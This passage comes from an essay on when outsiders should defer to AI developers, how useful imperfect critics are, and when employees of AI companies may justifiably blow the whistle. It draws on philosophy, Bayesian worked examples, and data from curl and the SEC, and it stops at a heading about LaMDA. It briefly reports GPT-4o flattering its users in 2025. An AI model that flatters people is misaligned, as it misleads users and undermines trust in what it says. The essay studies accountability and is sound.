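Scrutiny faces a different challenge from philosophers who think that people often do better by *deference*, accepting an expert's judgement in place of their own. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the second would act better, by the reasons that apply to them, by following the first person's instructions than by deciding for themselves. When this condition holds, Raz argued, the instruction should replace the second person's own reasons on the matter rather than being weighed alongside them. Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), extended the idea from action to belief. She argued that if I have good grounds to think someone is more likely than I am to reach the truth on a question, their belief should replace my own reasons for believing one thing or another about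 it.

Simple arithmetic supports deferring to a fallible authority, even if doing so sounds servile. Suppose a developer judges correctly whether a model is dangerous 90% of the time, and an outsider does so 70% of the time. An outsider who always accepts the developer's judgement will be right 90% of the time. One who accepts it only when the two agree is always following their own judgement, and so will be right only 70% of the time. Departing from the developer's judgement helps only when the outsider can tell that their own is better, which is hard to do.

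Michael Huemer made a similar case in "Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?" (2005). He compared three ways of forming a view on a disputed public question: adopting the experts' view, assessing the arguments oneself, and suspending judgement. He argued that assessing the arguments oneself is usually less reliable than the alternatives. Experts have typically spent years on the question and know far more of the evidence. A layperson who reaches the same conclusion as the experts has gained little by thinking it through, and one who reaches a different conclusion is more likely to be wrong than they are.

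These arguments are strong for a question such as how much a malicious user could achieve by retraining a model, since the developer has the equipment and experience to find out. But they depend on outsiders already knowing that the developer is more reliable on that question. They also depend on the developer telling people what it believes, and ExxonMobil's public statements about global warming show that a company with excellent experts may not.

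Jennifer Lackey objects to the replacement view itself. If an authority's word replaces all of a person's own reasons, they have no way to notice when it is outrageous. Some users of GPT-4o in April 2025 could see that the model was flattering them. Anyone who had let OpenAI's judgement fully replace their own would have had to disregard what was on the screen. A defender can answer that a glaring error is a reason to stop treating someone as an authority, but a person can recognise the error only by using the reasons they were supposed to have set aside. Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisers, whose word is weighty evidence to consider alongside everything else they know.

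Raz himself allowed that some mistakes are clear even to people who could not have done the work. His example is a long sum in which exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction. If the answer is a whole number, anyone can see that it is wrong without adding up the column, while a far larger error might stay hidden until someone redid the sum. A person who compares a company's safety framework with its system card can catch similarly clear errors. They might find, for instance, that the company promised a test in the framework but did not mention it in the system card. The company's greater expertise is no reason to overlook that omission.

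### What a non-expert can check

People who cannot judge a model may still be able to judge the developer. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts' expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. A novice could use all five if a developer said its new model was safe to release and a critic with some expertise disagreed.

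The arguments will mostly rest on statements the novice can't check, such as what a score on a biology test implies about real weapons. But the novice can still watch how the dispute goes. If one side answers every point and the other never does, Goldman sees some sign that the first side knows more. He warns against putting much weight on a quick, smooth delivery, because a well-coached speaker can sound better informed than they are.

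Disputes about AI models are further complicated because the two sides don't have the same evidence. A critic who doesn't answer the developer's latest test result may be unable to see it. A developer's failure to answer a specific public objection is more telling, because the developer has the data. OpenAI handled this well with its open model gpt-oss by publishing its reasons for rejecting some of its reviewers' suggestions.

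Agreement from other experts seems like better evidence, but Goldman used probability theory to show that it can be worth nothing. How far an expert's endorsement should raise a novice's confidence depends on a ratio. The top of the ratio is the chance that the expert would endorse the claim if it were true, and the bottom is the chance that the expert would endorse it if it were false. When a second expert agrees, the novice multiplies the first ratio by another:

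P(second expert endorses, given that the first does and the claim is true) ÷ P(second expert endorses, given that the first does and the claim is false)

For example, suppose a developer would call a safe model safe 90% of the time and a dangerous model safe 30% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 3, so if the developer calls a model safe, a novice who began with even odds should now be 75% confident that it is. An outside assessor then agrees with the developer. If the assessor ran independent tests and has the same rates, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 = 9, and the novice's confidence should rise to 90%. But if the assessor only read the developer's summary, and would endorse its conclusion 80% of the time whether or not the model was safe, the second ratio is 80 ÷ 80 = 1. The novice's confidence should then stay at 75%, even if ten more assessors of the same kind agree.

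Anthropic and its contractor Irregular both believed their test machines were offline, but their agreement was weak evidence because Anthropic had not confirmed this. By Goldman's reasoning, an assessor can add evidence without a completely separate investigation by going through the developer's argument and looking for objections the developer missed before agreeing. Such an assessor would have had some chance of noticing a mistake.

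In *When Experts Disagree*, David Coady (2006) accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea. But he denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is true in general, and he thinks the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A person who follows an expert may have chosen that expert with care. With AI models, a novice can often avoid the dispute by finding out whether the assessors ran their own tests.

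People judge expertise partly by degrees, accreditation and work experience. Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement, in which established members of a field certify that someone has mastered its basic methods and facts. AI companies employ many people with strong credentials in machine learning, but whether a model is safe to release also depends on biology, computer security and how millions of people will use it. A doctorate in machine learning doesn't certify knowledge of those subjects. Credentials also count for less where a field has not settled its methods, and OpenAI was still rewriting its safety framework when Astra approached the framework's highest danger level.

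A novice can often find out about interests and biases more easily than anything else. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have been testing better drugs, so the gap does not prove that money influenced the conclusions. But a novice with no other evidence would be right to trust the non-profits' reports more.

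AI developers earn money from releasing models, so novices should discount their assurances somewhat. Critics have interests too, since some work for rivals and others depend on readers or funders who respond to alarm. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole research community, because the novice can't correct for it by consulting other members. A novice can also use interests to decide when to believe a company. OpenAI stood to lose by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so its description of the model's faults deserves more credence than an equally brief assurance that the model was safe.

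Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether a solar eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but everyone there that day will be able to see whether it does. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

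The belief that a test machine is offline is a prediction of this kind, and it proved false within months. A claim that a model will not contribute to a catastrophe is much harder to check. If each release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, a company has a 99% chance of releasing ten models without one. If the risk is one in a hundred, the chance is still about 90%. A clean record after ten releases therefore barely helps to distinguish between the two risks, although one is ten times the other. The company's record on smaller claims, such as whether it ran the tests it promised, is more informative, though success with small claims may not carry over to large ones.

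### Trust without a consensus

Not everyone thinks novices can get far with such evidence. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends giving up on Goldman's question. Elizabeth Anderson (2011) is more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can judge whether scientists deserve trust and whether the trustworthy ones agree.

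Anderson advises readers to check whether scientists have the relevant expertise, are honest, and respond to evidence and arguments against their views. She ranks expertise on a scale from laypeople to the leaders of a field, and advises giving much more weight to people actively researching the question. Conflicts of interest and selective use of data count against a person's honesty. Scientists are unresponsive if they keep repeating a publicly refuted claim without answering the refutation, and a layperson can notice this without understanding the science.

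Refusing to share data "for no good reason" also counts against a scientist, but AI developers often have a good reason to withhold it. Publishing the details of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help somebody make one. The number of tests a company ran, or how long its testers had, is less obviously dangerous to publish. A novice can reasonably ask whether a developer keeps secret only what would be dangerous to reveal.

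Anderson's main example is climate change, where she finds it easy to show that a consensus exists. In a survey she cites, 75% of research papers endorsed or took for granted that humans are changing the climate, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. There is no comparable literature on an unreleased AI model, because most of the evidence is inside one company. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement on questions without a consensus.

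That is good advice about what to believe, but the company will still either release the model or hold it back, whatever outsiders conclude. If outsiders can't tell whether the company's experts are right, and the decision will affect them anyway, they have a good reason to want someone independent to check. Their uncertainty supports scrutiny more directly than the mere fact that experts can be wrong.

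Anderson also doubts that people will use the tests she describes. She blames irresponsible mass media, social circles that divide along party lines, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings are inconvenient to their values. These problems can affect how people judge AI experts too. The public may therefore misjudge experts even if it is able to assess them well, which weakens the case for scrutiny by the general public more than the case for scrutiny by competent outside bodies.

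### Believing, obeying and holding to account

Believing an expert, obeying an expert and holding an expert to account are separate things, so a person can believe an expert and still want her held to account. The members of a club may believe their treasurer's figures and pay the subscription she sets, and still appoint an auditor. They can do this without suspecting her of anything or being better at bookkeeping than she is.

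The arguments for deference concern what to believe and whose instructions to follow, so they have little bearing on accountability. Someone can accept every result in a system card and still want an outside organisation such as METR to inspect the tests. An engineer can carry out an instruction to launch a model and still report a concern about it to the board. Accountability may even be what makes deference reasonable, because Raz's condition holds only if following the authority works better than acting on one's own judgement, and someone has to check whether it does.

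The case for deference does affect who should do the checking. If most people are bad at judging AI models, it makes sense for competent assessors to examine the technical evidence and for the public to rely on their conclusions. The public would still defer to experts, but to ones with less at stake in the decision than the company.

The developer's technical authority counts for much less when the question is how much risk other people should bear. Anderson points out that scientists have no special expertise on value judgements, and she thinks ordinary people in a democracy are entitled to criticise a scientific theory for the values it incorporates. Suppose a release would earn a company $500 million and carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $100 million, much less than the revenue. The company could have both figures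 right and still owe an answer to the people who would suffer the damage. They might ask why they should carry this risk for someone else's profit and who would compensate them, and knowing how to train or test a model does not help anyone answer those questions.

Raz's condition gives the same result. The company would have authority over these people on this point only if it were better than they are at acting on the reasons that apply to them, including how much they value their own safety. That is hard to believe because the company has a stake in the release.

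If a company owes an explanation to the people it puts at risk, it owes them one even when its decision is correct, so this reason for scrutiny does not depend on error. The obligation to explain a decision does not require the company to hand over every document behind it. It also leaves open whether the company should explain itself to the public directly or to a government acting on the public's behalf.

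### "Experts have been wrong before"

Experts' past mistakes don't prove that a critic who disagrees with them now is right. Critics of AI companies can make the opposite mistake to blind deference by assuming that they do. A developer can be wrong in more than one direction. If it puts the chance of an accident at one in a thousand, the true figure may be one in a hundred or one in 100,000. One critic may want the company to stop a release while another wants it to loosen the safeguards. They can't both be right, but both can cite OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o.

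A past error is useful evidence when it has the same cause as the error a critic alleges. If OpenAI again set aside its testers' doubts because of good approval figures, a critic could fairly point to what happened with GPT-4o. That episode would be almost irrelevant to a dispute about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. There the critic would need evidence about the model or how the company tested it.

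## How accurate must a critic be to be worth hearing?

A critic can be wrong about most of the decisions they object to and still be worth hearing, as long as the errors they catch are serious and their objections take little time to examine. A worked example shows how much accuracy is enough, using illustrative figures because nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers.

Suppose a developer makes 100 safety decisions, and 10 of them are wrong in ways that its own staff won't correct. A critic flags as mistaken 60% of the wrong decisions (their *hit rate*) and 20% of the sound ones (their *false-alarm rate*). They therefore flag six of the 10 wrong decisions and 18 of the 90 sound ones, so six of their 24 flags, or 25%, are right.

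This is a low figure for someone who is three times as likely to flag a wrong decision as a sound one. It is low because sound decisions are nine times as common, which gives the critic many more chances to raise a false alarm. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result. In words, the chance that a flagged decision is wrong equals the chance that a decision is both wrong and flagged, divided by the chance that it is flagged at all. In symbols, where the upright bar means "given that":

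P(wrong | flag) = P(flag | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ [P(flag | wrong) × P(wrong) + P(flag | sound) × P(sound)]

= 0.6 × 0.1 ÷ [0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9] = 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 0.25

A developer is correct to call an objection from this critic "probably mistaken", even though the decision is now two and a half times as likely to be wrong as it seemed before the objection.

### When criticism pays for itself

In this example, an uncorrected error does 100 units of harm, counting everyone affected, and examining a flag takes effort equivalent to 5 units. Half of the six correct flags lead to a correction, since the developer may reject a good objection or act on it too late. The three corrections prevent 300 units of harm, and examining all 24 flags takes the equivalent of 120. The net gain is 180 units, even though three-quarters of the flags were mistaken.

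If L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of examining a flag, scrutiny breaks even when 3L = 24c, or L = 8c. It is worthwhile when an error costs more than eight times as much as examining a flag, because the developer has to examine 1 ÷ (0.25 × 0.5) = 8 flags to correct one error. A worse critic, whose flags are right only 5% of the time, would be worth hearing if an error cost more than 40 times as much as examining a flag. The required accuracy falls as errors become more expensive relative to examining flags. With the original critic, if each error cost $1 billion, it would be worth spending up to $125 million to examine each flag.

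Changing the other assumptions gives these results:

| Change to the example | Flags | Share that are right | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 25% | 180 |
| Hit rate falls to 20% | 20 | 10% | 0 |
| Only 2 of the 100 decisions are wrong | about 21 | 6% | −44 |
| The developer corrects a fifth of the errors rightly flagged | 24 | 25% | 0 |
| Hit rate rises to 80% | 26 | 31% | 270 |
| Hit rate falls to 40% and false-alarm rate to 10% | 13 | 31% | 135 |

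When the hit rate falls to 20%, the critic flags wrong and sound decisions equally often, so a flag gives no information about whether a decision is wrong. The developer could do as well by rechecking decisions at random. Random checks happen to break even here because an error costs exactly 20 times as much as an examination, and they would be worthwhile if errors cost more.

The same critic is less useful to a developer that makes fewer mistakes. With these costs, the critic is no longer worth hearing when fewer than about 3.6 in 100 of the developer's decisions are wrong. Nobody knows how often any real company's decisions are wrong.

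In the last two rows of the table, the critics' flags are equally accurate, but one critic produces twice the gain of the other. The one with the larger gain might have seen the developer's test results and so be able to spot more of its errors. The other might object only when fairly sure and so miss most of them. Cautious critics look better if people judge them by the share of their objections that prove right, but the cautious critic here is worth less than the original one, who was wrong three times out of four. Giving critics more access can do more good than asking them to be more careful.

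### What real reporting systems yield

No comparable counts exist for critics of AI developers, but two other systems that take reports from outsiders publish theirs. One belongs to curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. From April 2019 until early 2026, curl ran a bug bounty that paid for reports of security flaws.

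Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, counted the reports from the first five and a half years of its bug bounty in *curl bug-bounty stats*. Of 477 reports, 73 (about 15%) described real security flaws, 92 described ordinary bugs, 311 described neither, and one was still undecided. Stenberg nevertheless called the bounty, which had paid $84,260 in rewards, an "absolute and undisputed success". The team could usually dismiss the worst reports within minutes, but wrong reports that were long and plausible took much more work.

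Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that, by July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports to the curl project had turned out to describe genuine flaws. About a fifth were "AI slop", worthless reports written with a chatbot. Each report took three or four people perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes as long as three hours. At half an hour per person, the team spent at least 30 hours on reports for every genuine flaw, and some members might have had only three hours a week for curl. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

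The share of genuine flaws soon returned to its old level, at 15–16%, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Ending the payments may have had little to do with this, because Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes Stenberg as crediting mainly better AI tools. But the team was under more strain than before. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, at more than one a day. The flaws were also minor, and the most recent one that curl rated as highly severe dated from October 2023. Because each report took longer to examine and the errors it might correct mattered less, the benefit to curl of reading reports probably exceeded the effort by less than before.

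An AI developer was itself the critic in November 2026, when Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 reports of security vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five of them. Another 36 were real bugs that did not threaten security, and three were not bugs. The remaining report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. So 11% of the reports correctly identified a vulnerability, and 91% identified something that needed fixing. A critic of an AI company may similarly be wrong that a release is dangerous but right that the company tested it badly.

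The 11% also depends on who is judging. The curl team had recently raised its standard and now treats some far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. It may be wrong about some of them, and Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) invites outsiders to challenge the team's verdicts. If curl refuses to register a real vulnerability in the public catalogue, someone else can do so through an appeals process. A company that judged its own critics without such a check could make them look less accurate than they are.

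The other system belongs to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays whistleblowers whose information leads to a successful case. In the 2026 fiscal year it received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). That is one person for every 400 tips. This ratio doesn't measure the tips' accuracy, though it would be very low by curl's standards.

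A tip to the SEC can be accurate and still earn no award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that the information must be original, that the person must volunteer it before investigators ask, and that it must lead to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. An accurate tip therefore earns nothing if the staff don't use it or if the case ends in a $300,000 penalty. Awards in one year also tend to concern tips from earlier years, because the SEC has to win the case first.

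The number of cases also limits the number of awards. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, fewer than half as many as three years earlier, although tips had risen from about 18,000 to 26,000. Even if every tip had been true, most could not have led to a case. A regulator that received tips about AI developers would face the same limit, so a low rate of action might reflect its budget or priorities more than the quality of the tips.

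### When several critics agree

As with Goldman's experts, a second critic's agreement can add a lot of information or none. Suppose two critics both have the hit rate and false-alarm rate of the original example, and they are *independent*, meaning that among wrong decisions, and likewise among sound ones, each critic is equally likely to flag a decision whether or not the other does. Both will flag 36% of the wrong decisions (0.6 × 0.6) and 4% of the sound ones (0.2 × 0.2). Out of 100 decisions, they will both flag an average of 3.6 wrong ones and 3.6 sound ones, so a decision that both flag has a 50% chance of being wrong. If the second critic merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 25%.

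Even partial copying removes most of the extra evidence that a second critic's agreement provides. If the second critic copies the first half of the time and judges independently the other half, the chance that a decision flagged by both is wrong is about 31%, compared with 25% under full copying and 50% under full independence. An independent critic would also flag, on average, 2.4 of the four errors that the first critic missed, while a full copyist would flag none.

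Critics can lose their independence without copying each other. Two journalists may rely on the same leaked memo, or two biologists may read the same system card and both assume that a written test shows what a model could do in a laboratory. If the memo is misleading or the assumption is false, both critics will make the same mistake, so their agreement should not make anyone more confident that they are right.

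Several people often run the same AI tools on curl and report the same flaw. Elektroniktidningen describes identical reports arriving several days in a row. These duplicates are weak evidence that a flaw is serious, because a tool that gets the severity wrong for one person will probably get it wrong for the next. But they show that the flaw is easy to find with tools that attackers also have.

The SEC's total can mislead in a similar way, because it doesn't show how many people noticed wrongdoing. Tips rose from 12,322 in the 2022 fiscal year to 24,980 in 2024, but two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*. Tips from everyone else fell to below 11,000.

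### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes that a false alarm wastes only the time spent examining it. But a developer may give in to a mistaken objection and cancel a useful release or drop a good safeguard. If it did so for one in ten of the 18 false alarms, and each of these new mistakes also did 100 units of harm, the entire gain of 180 would disappear. The developer's skill at telling good objections from bad ones therefore matters as much as the critic's accuracy.

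People also raise more flags when doing so becomes easier. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quotes an example from the software company Contrast Security: an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which cost $128,000 in labour to review at half an hour each. Contrast Security sells security products and may have picked a striking case, but the imbalance between the cost of scanning and the cost of review is real. Whistleblowers' lawyers say AI is also causing a surge of tips to financial regulators (Jarvis, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, 2026). When staff receive more reports than they can examine, a good one may wait behind dozens of bad ones.

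The developer does most of the work of examining objections, while other people may suffer most of the harm from its errors. If only 30 of the 100 units of harm from each error fell on the developer, correcting three errors would save it 90 units, but examining the flags would take 120. The developer would then be better off ignoring critics, even though listening would benefit everyone taken together. Curl's team similarly does the work while billions of users benefit. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) explains that the team keeps reading reports out of duty to those users, to protect its reputation and because some members sell support to paying customers. An AI developer might have similar motives, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that it will.

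A developer that expects criticism may also change its behaviour. It might make decisions more carefully, a benefit the example ignores, or it might publish less, which would lower the critics' hit rate.

Finally, disclosure can do harm even when the critic is right, for instance by showing an attacker how to get around a safeguard. If each of the six correct flags did 30 units of such harm, that would again cancel the gain of 180. Curl accepted a small risk of this kind in October 2026, when it began handling reports of minor flaws in public so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, conceded that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit each flaw before a fix reached users. For that reason, curl still takes reports of serious flaws in private.

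## When is an employee justified in going outside the company?

An employee may go outside the company when she has good evidence of a serious danger, the people inside who could deal with it have had a fair chance to do so and have failed, and she reveals no more than she needs to. Most philosophers who write about whistleblowing accept something close to this. They disagree about where a duty to speak comes from and how sure the employee must be. Both disagreements matter for AI, because the conduct that creates a danger may be lawful, the harm may never happen, and experts may dispute that the danger exists.

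Whom the employee tells also matters. Telling the public raises the most ethical questions, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), and most philosophical accounts of whistleblowing concern public disclosure.

### Permission and duty

The business ethicist Richard De George set out the best-known conditions in a paper on the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. *DeGeorge's Conditions* (Lee, 2006) quotes them. Engineers may go public about a product's safety if the product will do serious and considerable harm, if they have told their superiors, and if they have then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

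None of these conditions refers to the law, so an AI company's employee can meet them even if the company has done nothing illegal. Most definitions of whistleblowing likewise extend beyond illegal acts, as Hersh notes in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*.

The requirement of serious harm is harder to apply when a product will probably cause no harm at all. If one car in 100,000 catches fire each year and a million are on the road, about ten will burn, so an engineer can truthfully say that the car will do harm. A model with a one-in-a-hundred chance of contributing to a catastrophe will probably not contribute to one. But a rule that forbade employees from warning about it for that reason would also forbid warnings about nuclear meltdowns. A sensible reading of the requirement counts a serious risk as a serious harm, discounted by its probability. Even so, no catastrophe would follow 99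 out of 100 such warnings, so an employee who was right to speak will usually look wrong afterwards.

The demand for convincing evidence is harder to meet when experts disagree. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. According to *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, NASA managers challenged the analysis and objected that the advice amounted to new launch criteria on the eve of the flight. The launch went ahead and seven astronauts died. The engineers were right, but an impartial observer that night would have heard qualified people disagreeing.

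An employee at an AI company can often avoid this difficulty by choosing a narrower claim. Experts may dispute for years whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but a few documents could settle whether the company skipped a test it had promised to run. The narrower claim reveals less about the danger, but it is more likely to convince someone who hasn't formed a view of that danger.

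The requirement that publicity will work is the hardest to meet, because an employee can rarely know how executives or officials will react. A later version of the conditions, reproduced in TU Delft's *Dealing with Ethical Dilemmas in Professional Engineering*, requires only good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost. Even so, De George's approach will often permit AI employees to speak but seldom oblige them to. Oddly, it also relieves employees of the duty to criticise their company in public if the company ignores all criticism.

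De George calls his conditions a rule of thumb, and the evidence an employee needs should depend on how much harm a mistaken report would do. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that an uncorrected error does 100 units of harm and a report has a 50% chance of getting a real error corrected. If the employee's suspicion has a probability *p* of being right, the report prevents 50*p* units of harm on average. A confidential report that does 5 units of harm, by taking up other people's time and causing them trouble, is worth making if *p* is above 10%. A public accusation that does 40 units of harm, through damaged reputations and leaked information, is worth making only if *p* is above 80%. The same suspicion can therefore justify an email to a compliance officer but not a call to a newspaper.

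### Complicity, loyalty and accusation

Michael Davis thinks De George's approach misdescribes why people blow the whistle. He says the obligation derives from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*). His 1996 paper "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" argues that people must reveal what they know if they learned it through voluntary work for a legitimate organisation, believe the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and believe their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

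Davis tested the theory on Roger Boisjoly, a Morton Thiokol engineer who told the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster what had happened before the launch. His testimony could not save the astronauts, who were already dead, but Davis argued that he had to testify because his silence would have made him part of a false record. A defender of De George can reply that a false record is dangerous, since NASA would rely on it when deciding whether to fly again.

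Davis's theory suits an AI employee whose work appears in a company's public assurances. An evaluator whose results support a misleading system card contributes to the deception, even if correcting the card would not stop the release. Resigning would not end her contribution, because the card would still rely on her results. The theory also explains why employees might disclose an incident that is already over, as some at OpenAI did when they told Reuters about the German wiki.

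Davis's theory fits honest mistakes less well. A company that sincerely underestimates a danger may be doing nothing seriously wrong, in which case its staff have no duty under the theory to speak out, however large the danger. Nor does an engineer on another team who notices the problem but has no part in it. De George's conditions cover both cases. Davis also requires the employee's beliefs to be true, so when experts disagree, she may be unable to tell whether she has the duty.

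Sissela Bok writes in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980) that whistleblowers "sound an alarm from within the very organization in which they work." She identifies three elements that make whistleblowing hard. It is dissent, so whistleblowers must take care to get the facts right. It breaches loyalty to colleagues, so they should first try to fix the problem inside the organization. It also accuses particular people, whom they owe fairness. Bok also thinks the risk should be concrete rather than a gloomy prediction.

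Many public warnings by AI employees express disagreement but contain little accusation. A researcher who says that her company is moving too fast, and reveals nothing confidential, is joining a public debate and hardly needs a special justification. If she says that the head of testing dropped a promised test to meet a launch date, she is accusing someone who may have had a good reason and should get a chance to give it before the accusation is published.

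Ronald Duska argues, according to a summary in an Oxford University Press textbook, that a company is not the kind of thing anyone can owe loyalty to. He may be right about companies, but the breach of loyalty Bok describes is partly a breach of loyalty to colleagues, and an employee can plainly owe them something.

Safety staff may also owe their employer less deference than other employees. *Whistleblowing and the Bioethicist's Public Obligations* (2014) argues that bioethicists, even those in private jobs, have no obligation to defer to people with private interests, and so have a special duty to speak out. A safety evaluator's job, like a bioethicist's, is to judge dangers to other people. The parallel is closest when the company cites her work as a reason for the public to trust it.

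### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
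2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns about risk with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise these concerns with the same bodies or in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

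The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their models' abilities and the weaknesses of their safeguards, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and financial reasons to avoid oversight. Without effective government oversight, they said, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from doing so. Existing protections did not solve this problem "because they focus on illegal activity", according to a passage quoted in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), and many of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve breaking the law.

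This argument weakens as oversight improves. California and the European Union have since introduced some rules for frontier developers. When an official can receive a report, an employee has reason to go to that official before going to a journalist. But a rule that requires a company to describe its tests will not by itself reveal that a description is false, so someone who knows what happened still has to report it.

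The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first. Until then, they said, staff should remain free to go to the public. De George is stricter and wants employees to use whatever internal channels the company has.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous staff hotline and new safety committee. The hotline meets only part of the signatories' request, which was for an anonymous process that also reached people outside the company. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, replied more sharply on social media. He supported some form of whistleblower protection but thought the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right. He predicted that product teams would then stop inviting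 them to sensitive discussions.

Achiam's reading omits the condition that other processes must have failed, but he has a point, because the letter lets the employee decide whether they have failed. A company could remove much of that discretion by defining failure in advance. For example, it could agree that a process has failed if the employee gets no written answer within 30 days or if the company releases the model before answering.

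### The case for keeping quiet

An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement promises secrecy partly in return for access to unreleased models and frank discussions that the company would otherwise keep from her. If employees may break that promise whenever they feel morally obliged to, the company has little reason to rely on it. Delmas (2015), writing about government secrets, treats unauthorised disclosure as wrong unless the discloser can justify it. Company secrets usually protect profits rather than a nation, but an employee who breaks a promise to the company still needs a reason.

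An employee's promise to her employer can't cancel what she owes to the people in danger, who never agreed to her silence. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his confidentiality agreements to describe how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed. Employees may also misunderstand what they have promised. One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues believed that reporting to the government would have breached a confidentiality agreement. An independent lawyer can check such a belief before the employee breaks a promise or keeps quiet unnecessarily.

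Trade secrets raise a different worry, because a company can't make one secret again after it leaks. A leaked training method could also harm the public by helping a less careful rival build a more dangerous model. Wilson and colleagues reply that whistleblowers often don't need to reveal such secrets. The finding that a model poses a substantial risk may not be a trade secret, even if the training method is. If the evidence does contain secrets, the employee can give it only to the authorities. This is a good reply, but officials can leak secrets too, and a single test report may include both the finding and the method.

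Some information, such as the details of how a safeguard fails, is dangerous no matter who owns it. An employee of an AI developer can give those details to a regulator and a redacted report to anyone else, just as curl's programmers take reports of serious flaws in private. Readers of the redacted report have to take more of it on trust. Redaction also may not be enough, because attackers who learn that a model has a certain weakness know where to look.

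Achiam's worry about candour is harder to answer, because disclosure to a regulator can also make colleagues more guarded. Engineers who fear that an unflattering message will end up in an investigation may stop writing their doubts down. Internal checks depend on people admitting what they don't know, and they do catch serious problems, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Disclosure would do the least damage if it were narrow and predictable, with employees going outside only over serious risks, only after asking for an answer, and only with the documents that bear on the decision. Silencing staff also damages candour, because people who expect punishment for raising a concern tend not to raise it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in AI companies.

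An insider may see only part of the evidence. A test that looks alarming to one team may look harmless to a committee that has seen the results of five others. The risk of a mistaken disclosure grows with the number of people who could act alone, a problem the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose 100 employees know about a sound decision, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it must be exposed. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

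That is a strong argument against letting each employee decide alone what the public should know, but a weak one against reporting to a body that can collect the missing evidence. Such a body may also find a pattern across reports from different teams, even if a single report may be misleading. Wilson and colleagues describe whistleblowers at Boeing who had each seen safety hazards but did not know about one another, so they could not present the whole story.

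### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

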